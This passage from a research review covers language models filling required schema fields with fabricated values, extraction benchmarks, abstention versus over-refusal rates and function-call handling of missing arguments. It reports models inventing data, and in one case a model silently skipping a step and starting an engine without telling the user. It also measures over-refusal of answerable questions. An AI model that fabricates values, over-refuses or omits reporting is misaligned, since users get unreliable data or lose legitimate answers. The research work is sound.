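The same doubt applies to the posts, because someone could reasonably take 12,400 likes as a sign of approval. That makes "positive" closer to over-inference than to pure invention, though it is still an unsupported value if the field is meant to record what the replies said. The number of likes gives no similar basis for listing themes from unseen replies.

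### The unused null markers

Models in the main experiment could refuse the schema, so Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding, which made refusal in prose impossible. These models fabricated values in 98% to 100% of trials without null markers, and all five did so in 100% of trials when the decoder allowed null markers.

None of them used a null marker for sentiment, main themes or representative reaction, the three fields that determine whether a record counts as fabricated. They used one 12 times in a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical output, the model called the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that nobody had written and then marked controversy as "insufficient_evidence". Usman reports 203 trials in total, but the results table accounts for 200.

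Usman reads this as selective behaviour, in which models "decline to spend" the marker where using it would mean giving no answer. The results do not require that interpretation. These five models fabricated in 82% to 100% of free-text trials, so they may simply have given the null marker a low probability in the important fields. As explained in the previous section, a model may still be unlikely to produce a token that the format allows. All 12 uses came from two models, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used a null marker, so their outputs show no selectivity.

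Field order may matter too. A model writes a record from start to finish, and once it has written "positive", inventing themes to match is more consistent than leaving them blank. If controversy came last, as in Usman's typical output, the model filled it in with the other answers already in context. The choice of marker may also matter, because two of the three important fields used null, and only sentiment and controversy offered "insufficient_evidence". Repeating the trials with the fields in reverse order, and recording the marker's probability in each field before masking, would test both possibilities.

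### When the prompt and the schema conflict

Usman tested a prompt with an explicit-only rule, which forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say so when there was no data on reactions. When models answered in free text, the rule cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. When the output format had required fields, the rule made no difference for four of six models: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, and Opus fabricated little with or without the rule.

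This is the weakest part of PhantomFill, with only ten trials per model. Even ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. The free-text comparison came from an earlier version of the task. Its starting rate was 39%, well below the 75% that the thirteen models averaged in the main experiment, so the drop to 4% isn't directly comparable with the results for required fields.

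The models in the test also could not obey both instructions. A model that followed the ban had to break the schema, as Phi-4 did when it entered null where the schema did not allow it. The test therefore measures which instruction takes priority. A schema that permits null would remove the conflict, but Usman does not report results for the ban combined with null markers, the combination most people would want to use.

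Some extraction tests tell models to follow the schema even when a value is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, does this for required fields. If a model cannot find the value and the schema supplies no default, it should pick the first permitted value of an enum or fill a text field with "#" characters. It may return null only where the schema allows it. For the bumblebee note, these rules would put "France" in the country field. Unlike a "#", which looks like a placeholder, this "France" would look the same as a country stated in the note.

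Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, studied the same kind of conflict with questions that did have answers. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so they had to rely on the definitions they received. In one condition the prompt had the correct definitions while the schema's field description had them swapped around. Accuracy changed as follows, without extra reasoning:

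| Model | Correct prompt only | With wrong definitions in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |

A schema can override a correct prompt, but how often it does depends on the model. Haiku was the most easily misled here, yet it was the model that always refused PhantomFill's required schema. Following the text of a schema and filling every field in it therefore seem to be separate tendencies that need separate tests.

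Field names can act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that renaming fields without changing the structure changed accuracy on mathematics problems. The effects varied by model, and putting instructions in both the prompt and the field names sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Tests with real documents

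PhantomFill has one author, uses synthetic inputs and covers two kinds of document. Usman reached the commercial models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but in *Padding to k* (October 2026), Barali and Paudel tested a closely related problem on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They registered their plan before the main run. They asked eight open models to list items of a given type and varied the minimum number of entries the schema required.

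When the document contained fewer items than the minimum, many models filled the list with other entries. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, an unrelated sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across the eight models, 34.5% of lists were too long when the schema set no minimum. This rose to 55.4% when the prompt showed a minimum of three or five, and to 90.1% when constrained decoding enforced it. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so the failure differs from the one in PhantomFill, where the inputs had nothing to copy.

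The closest match to a required field is a list that must have at least one entry. Barali and Paudel tried this on 105 documents that contained no items of the requested type:

| Schema | Outputs with at least one false entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one, shown in the prompt | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, enforced | 82.4% |
| Minimum of one, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

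Here the null marker removed the whole effect of the required entry. This result, from open models under constrained decoding, is much better than PhantomFill's. One likely reason is that the prompt also told the models to use "N/A" if the information was not available. Model size may also have helped, since several of the models were larger. The two smallest barely used "N/A" in the tests with higher minimums and still padded 83% and 90% of their lists. Usman's finding that open models never use a null marker therefore seems to hold for some small models, but not for open models in general.

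Allowing "N/A" helped less when the document contained some real items but fewer than the schema required. With minimums of three or five, it cut the share of lists padded with false entries from 90.1% to 51.0%. Schemas with such minimums are rare, however. The paper cites a collection of 9,542 real schemas in which 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects, and only 0.3% required two or more.

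Many software libraries check a record against the schema and, if it fails, send it back to the model with an error message. These automatic retries often led models to overfill lists that they had rightly left short. Barali and Paudel used one retry for each list that fell below a minimum length shown in the prompt but not enforced by software. The share of these lists with more entries than the source supported rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3.

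### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

An enum works like a multiple-choice question, so research on questions with no correct option is relevant. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about images, with and without a list of possible answers. For one category of images, GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time with the list and 89% without it. The difference between these conditions resembles that between an enum and a text field. Both conditions used the same questions, whereas PhantomFill compared different fields.

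How much a "none of the above" option helps depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from its lists and added this option. Models picked it 93% to 100% of the time when the remaining choices were random, but only 7% to 37% of the time on lists from the legal dataset ECtHR that kept each question's own plausible wrong answers. A null marker may therefore work well when a document has nothing to do with the field, and badly when the document contains something that resembles an answer, as when a report gives its publication year but not the survey year.

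Models also vary widely in how often they choose a wrong option when no correct one is available. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct option and told eleven models in the instructions that they could answer "none". They still chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) found that the size of a stated penalty for errors made little difference. Telling models explicitly that there might be no valid option reduced wrong choices for each model but never eliminated them. This agrees with the earlier evidence that naming the option to abstain matters more than stating a penalty.

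### Why tests of accuracy missed the problem

Researchers had studied the effects of output formats before PhantomFill, but mostly with questions that had answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and other formats on older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy on reasoning tasks often fell when the models had to use a structured format. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of school mathematics problems when asked for JSON without a specified schema, but 23% when the prompt specified one. On classification tasks, JSON often did as well as free text or better, which the researchers attributed to the format limiting the possible answers.

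In *Say What You Mean* (2024), a reply on behalf of the structured-output company dottxt, Kurt pointed out that the prompts for the two formats differed. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher with structured output than without it on all three reasoning tasks.

Later studies conflict on whether any loss comes from requesting a format or from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that six open models lost an average of 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 from enforcement. Most of the recent commercial models they tested lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open models. Asking for JSON caused almost no loss, while enforcing it caused a loss of between 1.2 and 25.3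 points, depending on the model.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer. At each token of that answer, add up the probabilities of all the legal tokens, and let Z be the product of these sums. Constrained decoding raises the probability of the correct answer to

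P / Z

Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, and the paper notes that the conclusion can fail otherwise.

A required field without a null marker breaks that assumption whenever the document lacks the value. Suppose a model gives null a 70% probability, invented sentiments 10% and explanations in prose 20%, with each treated as a single token. If the schema allows null, blocking the prose raises null to 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. If the schema forbids null, an invented sentiment becomes certain. Constrained decoding can thus improve a model's answers in every test with answerable questions and still guarantee an unsupported value when the document lacks the answer and the schema forbids null.

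### Field order and reasoning before the answer

Field order affects accuracy because a model can use only what it has already written. Tam and colleagues found that on one task GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a single puzzle, asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a reasoning template. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini got only 10% of hard mathematics problems right when it had to reply through a function call, which in practice kept it from reasoning first.

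Letting models work through a problem before they give the final formatted answer can help a great deal. Lin put a required reasoning field before the category field, which raised scores by 15 to 24 percentage points on every model that had room to improve. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format.

It is much less clear that reasoning makes a model leave a field blank. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and still fabricated a value every time when fields were required. In *Padding to k*, turning on reasoning for Qwen3.5-9B raised the share of lists with too many entries from about 45% to 82%. The model noted the shortage of items in its reasoning in nearly nine out of ten of the padded cases. Both results come from schemas that required an entry. An experiment that puts a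 reasoning field before a nullable one, using documents that lack the value, would show whether reasoning helps when the model can return null.

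## Benchmarks that contain fields with no answer

In PhantomFill's main experiment, no question had an answer. Real documents usually supply some of the requested values and omit others, so a benchmark built on such documents needs a rule for scoring blanks, and that rule can change which system ranks first.

### How to score a blank

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name ExtractBench. Ferguson and colleagues published theirs in February 2026 at the company Contextual AI. LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software called LlamaExtract, released the other in July, described in *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026). Both compare a system's output with a reference record, but they treat blanks differently:

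| Reference record | System returns | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | Correct | Correct |
| A value | A different value | Accuracy error | Wrong |
| A value | null | No named category | Wrong |
| A value | No such field | Omission | Wrong |
| null | null | No named category | Correct |
| null | No such field | No named category | Correct |
| null | A value | Hallucination | Wrong |

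Contextual AI distinguishes a null from a missing field and labels each error by type. LlamaIndex treats a missing field as null, credits a correct blank, and counts every error on a single-valued field the same way.

The bumblebee note from the first section can show what difference this makes. The note gives the species and the pathogen but not the family, country, year or body mass. Suppose three systems process it:

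- System A copies both values and invents the other four.
- System B copies the species and returns null for everything else, including the pathogen.
- System C copies both values and leaves the other four fields out of its record.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only the two fields that have a value | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Score all six, with a missing field equal to null (LlamaIndex) | 33% | 83% | 100% |
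| Score all six, with a missing field always wrong | 33% | 83% | 33% |
| Omissions and invented values | 0 and 4 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The system that invented four values ties for first place under the first rule but comes last under LlamaIndex's rule, which would give a higher score, 67%, to a record containing only nulls.

However, LlamaIndex's rule doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions. A system that copied both values and invented only a country would score 83%, the same as System B, which invented nothing but missed the pathogen. A user who cares more about one of these errors needs a separate count of each.

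Giving credit for nulls can also inflate the score of a system that leaves too many fields blank. LlamaIndex's schemas for US income-tax returns have more than 1,300 fields, including some for optional schedules that a given return may not include. The score of an all-null record would be a useful baseline for forms like these.

### Benchmarks that do not test blanks

Some extraction benchmarks include only fields whose answers are in the source. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on encyclopedia passages, scanned pages and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. Its main measure is the share of reference values that a model matches exactly. The best scores were 83.0% on the passages, 67.2% on the scanned pages and 23.7% on the meetings, although nearly all the leading models' records followed the schema.

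These figures are weak evidence of whether models leave fields blank when they should. The researchers state that the text contains the relevant answers. Adding a field that the reference record lacks doesn't change a model's main score, though it lowers a separate measure of structure.

The benchmark can still detect unsupported detail inside a filled field. In one example, the source supports "country music artist" but a model returns "American country music artist". Exact matching marks this wrong, but it also marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American", a normalisation many users would accept. Correct list items are also marked wrong if they appear in a different order. The gap between valid records and correct values therefore does not measure how often models invent details.

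*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared 22 models under five prompting strategies. It measured token-level accuracy and document-level validity, neither of which tests how models handle fields with no answer. It found that prompting strategy mattered more than model size. The right strategy made weaker models more likely to produce valid records but also increased the number of errors in meaning, so the data can get worse even as the validity rate rises.

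### Contextual AI's ExtractBench

The published results for Contextual AI's benchmark give the share of records that are valid and the share of fields that pass. The benchmark has the categories needed to count invented values, but neither the main results nor the appendices report hallucinations and omissions separately.

The benchmark contains 35 PDF documents: credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and company financial reports. Human annotators spent 67.9 hours preparing the reference records. Ferguson and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, on every document. They prompted the models for "all the required information" and did not tell them how to handle missing values.

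Of the 210 attempts, 107 produced a valid record, and 4.6% of fields passed. The pass rate was this low mainly because no model returned a valid record for any financial report. The schema for those reports has 369 fields, and every field in an invalid record counts as failed. The pass rate was 28.0% for the other four document types. Among valid records alone it was 72.9%, but those records came disproportionately from the easier documents.

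Most of the 103 invalid records had nothing to do with invented values. In 41 cases the model returned nothing, and in 31 it put a stray comma in the JSON. Another 20 failed because Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with each provider's structured-output mode, the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, even though the mode's constrained decoding should have removed the formatting errors.

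| Measure | Schema in the prompt | Structured-output mode |
|---|---|---|
| Valid records, all documents | 107 of 210 | 77 of 210 |
| Valid records, résumés | 26 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Valid records, all other documents | 81 of 168 | 77 of 168 |
| GPT-5.2 pass rate, research papers | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 pass rate, research papers | 0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass rate, research papers | 49.0% | 0% |
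| GPT-5 pass rate, credit agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |

Nearly all the fall came from the résumés, because all three providers rejected the résumé schema. For the other documents, the number of valid records barely changed. Structured output also helped some models greatly. With the schema in the prompt, GPT-5.2 had returned a valid record for only one of the six research papers, so much of its improvement probably came simply from returning usable records.

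The paper's totals make structured output look worse than its model-by-model results do. It reports a combined pass rate of 14.7% for research papers with structured output, but the six models' individual rates average 24.5%, higher than the 20.8% they achieved without it.

Ferguson and colleagues suggest that models did worse on complex schemas partly because constrained decoding stops them from skipping a difficult section. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this cause. It also did not show whether structured output changed the number of invented values, since a rejected schema and a fabricated date both lower the pass rate.

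### LlamaIndex's ExtractBench

LlamaIndex's benchmark is larger, with 370 documents of 67 types, and it tests blanks more directly. Zhang and colleagues told the general-purpose commercial models and the coding agents to use null for anything absent from the document. Their "dense documents" category includes forms full of labels, boxes and handwriting. They report that the typical failure on these is inventing a value for a blank field.

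If a checkbox on a form appears without a mark, the reference value is "false". If the page is missing from the filing, the value is null. The benchmark accepts either answer for some boxes. The difference between "false" and null resembles the difference in clinical records between a negative finding and one that is not mentioned.

The main score is F1, here combining precision (the share of returned values that are correct) with recall (the share of expected values that the system returns correctly). A correct null counts towards both. The table shows eight of the fourteen systems:

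| System | All documents | Dense forms | Documents returned, of 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 95.4% | 370 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.1% | 370 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4% | 86.5% | 352 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3% | 93.2% | 353 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 81.1% | 336 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 78.8% | 327 |
| Datalab | 64.5% | 53.1% | 347 |
| NuExtract3 | 47.9% | 59.0% | 356 |

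LlamaIndex's own product ranks first overall, though it leads Codex by only 0.3 points on dense forms. LlamaIndex also designed the benchmark and ran the tests, so an independent repetition would be useful. The company has released the documents and scoring code, and a human annotator checked every field on the scanned forms, which makes the results easier to verify.

The scores for dense forms reflect misread handwriting, missed checkboxes and values placed in the wrong field as well as invented values, so they are not rates of invention. A document scores zero if the system returns nothing for it, which particularly affects forms with large schemas. Gemini, for example, returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields.

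A model can fill a blank field with text from elsewhere in the document. On one page, a medical payment notice gave a status for each claim but not for the service lines within it. Datalab copied the claim's status, "APPROVES" or "DENIES", into the blank fields for those lines, and GPT-5.4 Nano entered part of a section heading. LlamaExtract and Claude Code left the fields empty. A check that looks only for matching text would accept Datalab's entries because both words appear on the page.

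On another form, Gemma 4 26B left one water-volume field empty, entered its number in the next field and pushed each later number down by one place, so four fields held numbers that belonged elsewhere on the form. LlamaIndex's score records five errors, without separating the one omission from the four accuracy errors.

Under LlamaIndex's scoring rules, precision and recall fall together for single-valued fields, so a gap between them can come only from repeated records, such as table rows. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini's precision was 83.7% but its recall was only 26.5%, because it returned some rows accurately and left out many others.

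### What high recall can reveal

Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* that very high recall in small models is a sign of hallucination rather than success. They tested seven open models on eight US hydropower licences, divided into 209 passages of about 1,000 words. The models had to extract 17 fields from each passage, such as the dam's name and the minimum water flow. A single passage is unlikely to contain all 17 values, so many fields should have no answer.

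The usual definitions are

precision = correct values returned / all values returned

recall = correct values returned / all values in the reference

Suppose 20 of 100 fields have an answer. Two systems find all 20 values, but the first leaves the other 80 fields blank and the second invents values for them. Both have 100% recall, but the first has 100% precision and the second only 20%. Inventing values for fields with no answer lowers precision without changing recall, so high recall alone is not evidence of hallucination.

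The study's precision figures offer better support for its conclusion. When the models extracted all the fields in one step, the results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 |
| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 |

About four in five values from the three smallest models did not match the reference. Some of these may have been misread rather than invented, because precision counts both as errors. Qwen 32B had much higher recall than Qwen 14B and slightly higher precision, so higher recall does not always come with lower precision.

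Surprisingly, a model with 0.6 billion parameters appears to find 97.5% of the correct values, while one with 14 billion finds 49%. This may be because the scoring counted a wrong value as a false positive but not also as a missed answer. Recall would then measure how often a model filled a field that had an answer, even if it filled it wrongly. That would make the researchers' interpretation easier to understand, but counting the values entered in blank fields would still be a more direct test.

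Yoon and colleagues also cite two water-flow fields on which every model had an F1 of zero, which they attribute to models hallucinating values when the documents lack the information. But if the reference contains no values for a field, no model can return a correct one, so F1 can't rise above zero whether a model invents one value or 209.

Some models achieved perfect recall after checking their own answers, which is harder to explain. Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000 after a strict check rejected 91.2% of its values. Rejecting values cannot add correct ones, so recall against the same reference could not have risen. The two figures must come from different calculations, and the 1.000 figure is not good evidence about the model.

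Another weakness is that GPT-4o mini produced the reference record. The researchers adjusted the process after the first version rejected too many values for a meaningful comparison. If GPT-4o mini missed a value that was in the licence, the study would count a correct extraction of it as false.

### Measuring abstention and over-refusal

A fair test must measure more than invented values, because a system can avoid them all by leaving every field blank. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two rates. Its 3,182 questions are in Chinese and concern products sold on livestreams. The evidence can include product images, video, speech and written descriptions. The researchers removed some sources and edited some of the text to create gaps and contradictions.

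| State of the evidence | Questions | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 794 | Answer |
| A source is missing, but the rest is sufficient | 1,720 | Answer |
| Too little evidence | 242 | Abstain |
| An unresolved conflict | 426 | Abstain |

The second state matters because a missing source doesn't always mean a missing answer. A photograph may show that a garment has long sleeves even if the video and product details are unavailable. In total, 2,514 questions are answerable and 668 require abstention. The two rates are

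correct-abstention rate = abstentions on the 668 questions that require one / 668

over-refusal rate = abstentions on the 2,514 answerable questions / 2,514

A system that always abstains scores 100% on both, and one that never abstains scores 0% on both. A good system has a high first rate and a low second one. The benchmark also asks each model to choose one of four responses and identify the state of the evidence. The table shows six of the ten models:

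| Model | Correct response | Correct evidence state | Correct abstention | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.83% | 38.50% | 97.01% | 16.19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.10% | 76.59% | 96.56% | 20.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.63% | 44.39% | 91.02% | 19.94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.28% | 31.49% | 74.55% | 21.44% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 76.08% | 26.43% | 22.60% | 27.20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.54% | 23.29% | 15.87% | 26.15% |

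GPT-5.5 chose the correct response most often, but it identified the state of the evidence on only 38.50% of questions. Shan and colleagues conclude that models can select correct answers without understanding the evidence behind them. But the gap may partly reflect the labels. A model that always knew when to abstain, but called every answerable question "complete", would be wrong on the 1,720 questions with a missing source. It would score 46% even if all its other labels were correct.

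GPT-5.5 decided when to abstain much better than its evidence labels suggest. It answered about 20 of the 668 questions on which it should have abstained. More often, it abstained when it could have answered, which happened on about 407 questions. At that rate, an extraction project would lose roughly one in six available values.

The two Qwen models, by contrast, abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so their abstentions were a misleading sign of missing or conflicting evidence.

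Most of the 668 questions involve conflicting sources, and only 242 simply lack enough evidence. The overall abstention rate may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle missing information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions and reference answers, then got the two highest scores for choosing the correct response. Human reviewers checked every question, but helping to write them may still have given the two models an advantage.

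### Training on pairs with different evidence

Shan and colleagues also tried to teach four open models when to abstain. They first trained the models on 7,996 examples with reference answers, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of inputs with the same question and response options but different evidence. In some pairs, the second version lacked only a redundant source, so the model should give the same answer. In others, it lacked the last piece of evidence sufficient to answer the question, so the model should abstain.

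Each round of the second stage works as follows:

1. The model writes two responses to each version of the question.
2. The software scores each response separately. The highest possible score is lower for an answer without sufficient evidence than for an unnecessary abstention.
3. It combines each response to the first version with each response to the second, which gives four combinations.
4. It adds a bonus to each combination for every part of the response that is correct in both versions.
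5. It averages each response's results across its combinations, compares that average with the other response to the same version, and makes the better response more likely in future.

The score for a combination is

M = (r₁ + r₂)/2 + 0.25C

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two versions' separate scores, and C is the weighted share of six parts that the model gets right in both versions. The parts include the chosen response, the cited sources and the decision to abstain. When only one version has sufficient evidence, a model that always answers or always abstains gets no bonus for the abstention decision, because it must answer that version and abstain on the other.

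The table gives the correct-abstention rate followed by the over-refusal rate:

| Model | Before training | After training on examples | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% / 26.2% | 53.0% / 22.5% | 59.1% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% / 27.2% | 83.2% / 13.4% | 89.1% / 11.2% |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 47.3% / 23.0% | 92.2% / 29.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% / 32.8% | 86.4% / 26.0% | 94.6% / 26.0% |

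Most of the improvement in correct abstention came from the first stage, which used ordinary examples. The pairs then raised correct abstention by another six to eight points without increasing over-refusal. Both Qwen models also became less likely to refuse answerable questions, but TLive-Omni-4B still refused more of them than before any training.

Further experiments suggest that the bonus for getting both versions right matters. Without it, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost the gains from the second stage, abstaining correctly 49.9% of the time and refusing 22.2% of answerable questions. Replacing the bonus with one for two completely correct responses also removed most of the benefit, possibly because a model rarely gets every part of both responses right and so has little to learn from.

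Training also reduced a broader error rate, which counts answers given without sufficient evidence, citations of unavailable sources and incorrect values. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, this rate fell from 28.0% to 14.1% after the first stage and to 12.4% after the second. The training and test questions came from different sources but used the same kinds of gaps and edits. The researchers did not test whether the models also improved on ordinary documents.

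### Function calls with a missing value

A similar problem arises when a model operates software through function calls. A function call names an action and supplies the values the action needs, called arguments. If the user leaves out a required argument, the model should usually ask for it. For example, someone who says "fill up my car" may not have said how many litres to buy.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines this decision using conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used set of tests. In 107 pairs built around a value that the user leaves out, Qwen3.8-Max decided correctly whether to act 82.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 81.8%, and the smallest Gemma model tested scored 70.1%. Current models therefore make many mistakes even when they can ask a question. Extraction software often runs without a user to ask, so the model has to return a null instead.

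Models may be worse at detecting a missing function than a missing value. The same study tested 116 pairs in which the required function was missing, and all seven models for which it gives figures scored lower on these. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B correctly asked how much fuel to add, but when the refuelling function was missing, it skipped refuelling without telling the user and started the engine. Another model, xLAM-2-8b, called the missing function anyway in 92.3% of the 78 failures the researchers examined.

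Tests of function calls also need a rule for which values count as supplied by the user. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, accepts "ORD" when a user says "Chicago O'Hare", because the airport code is a standard equivalent. It also accepts simple arithmetic, results from earlier function calls, and a choice from a fixed list if the user's stated intention clearly supports it. An argument counts as fabricated only if the judge can't trace it to any of these sources. This rule would probably allow expanding "B. terrestris" to "Bombus terrestris", but not adding "United Kingdom" to the bumblebee record.

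## Studies of scientific literature: added taxonomic ranks and unstated steps

Biological databases usually record an organism's family, order and class as well as its species, but a research paper may give only the species or a common name. If the schema has fields for the other ranks, a model can fill them only from what it learned in training. For "B. terrestris", it would be correct to add the family Apidae. For a goby, the model may enter the order Perciformes, which older reference works use, although many newer ones use Gobiiformes. If the name belongs to no known organism, any family the model enters is invented.

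The text supports none of these entries. A current database can correct an outdated order, but the family of a non-existent species should stay blank. A common name can also require a blank family. "Spider" identifies the order Araneae, which has many families, so no single family is right.

### Tools that fill gaps on purpose

In *SpeciMate*, Stenhouse and Thrall (2025) describe software that uses models such as GPT-4.1 to turn photographs of museum specimens into records. They consider it an advantage that a model can infer families, countries and approximate coordinates from a label, because this may save curators work.

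Their prompt for pressed plants tells the model to leave a field empty if the value is not in the text, but to work out the latitude and longitude if necessary and then enter "AI" in a separate field. For a plant collected near Guru village in Papua in 1954, the model supplied coordinates and marked them this way. A curator can then find and check them, but an inferred country gets no such mark. The mark can also mislead, as when another label already gave the coordinates in faint pencil and the record repeated them with "AI" beside them, perhaps because the model had converted them to decimals. Stenhouse and Thrall mention occasional inventions, such as "John Doe" as the collector, but give no error rates.

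It is safer to keep the original name and the added classification in separate columns. *Calendula L. (Asteraceae) specimens held at AVE*, which describes plant specimens at a Portuguese university, has columns for family and genus and a separate column for the identification in the original record. *Protocol for low-cost photographic digitization and automated HTML publication* (2026) recommends a similar separation for insect collections. It also tells users to check every automatically extracted value against the image or the original material.

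### How much taxonomy models remember

Added ranks are often correct because models have learned a lot of taxonomy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and two open models on 21,955 species from the Red List, the main international inventory of extinction risk. The models chose each species' classification, kingdom through family, from a list of options. Their accuracy averaged 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when the wrong options were close relatives. A model filling an open field has no list to choose from, so it may be less accurate.

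The same models were far less accurate about where species live. Uryu reports that 77% of the countries they listed were wrong. In the bumblebee record, then, a family that a model fills in from memory is much more likely to be correct than a country.

Obscure names are a harder test. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 bacterial names and gave them to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. Some names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field". Others were invented Latin, or combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum". The prompt told the models to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name was not real. It did not ask them to classify the bacteria.

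In 33.6% of the 11,399 answers, the model still assigned the name to one of the three knowledge groups. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names.

Allowing Llama 3 8B, a small model, to answer "NA" did little to stop it from claiming knowledge of unreal names. It claimed some knowledge of 98% of these names with the shortest prompt, which did not mention unreal names, and of 97.5% with a longer prompt that did. The longest prompt, which also defined each level of knowledge by criteria such as the number of scientific articles, lowered the figure to 74%.

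The models had no document to read, so this experiment tests recall rather than extraction. If a paper did name "Temporibacter coli", another of the invented bacteria, an extraction model should copy the name, since the paper might be describing a new species. The results are more relevant when the schema includes fields for facts about the organism that the paper does not give. Even these fields do not always have to be left blank, since the real genus in "Mycobacterium ferrum" is enough to determine the family.

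### Extracting names and looking up the ranks

The largest of these studies did not ask the model for ranks at all. In *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature*, Keck, Broadbent and Altermatt (October 2026) collected reports of one species eating, infecting or otherwise affecting another. Their workflow had four steps:

1. Software searched 99,555 ecology articles for paragraphs with at least two organism names and one of 43 terms for interactions. This left 545,967 paragraphs from 83,910 articles.
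2. GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version, read each paragraph and returned the two names, the paper's term for the interaction and a general category such as parasitism. The prompt told it not to assume prior knowledge about the organisms.
3. A separate program matched each name to an entry in the NCBI Taxonomy, a large reference database, and took the classification from there. "Dog" and "Canis familiaris", for example, lead to the same entry.
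4. The researchers discarded any interaction with an unmatched name and merged duplicates.

GPT-4o returned 649,319 possible interactions, of which 144,402 remained at the end of the workflow. To measure accuracy, one annotator with a background in ecology read 500 random paragraphs and found 327 interactions. The workflow had found 229 of these and extracted 27 incorrect ones, which gives a precision of 89.5% (95% confidence interval 83.8% to 94.2%) and a recall of 70.0% (63.1% to 76.8%).

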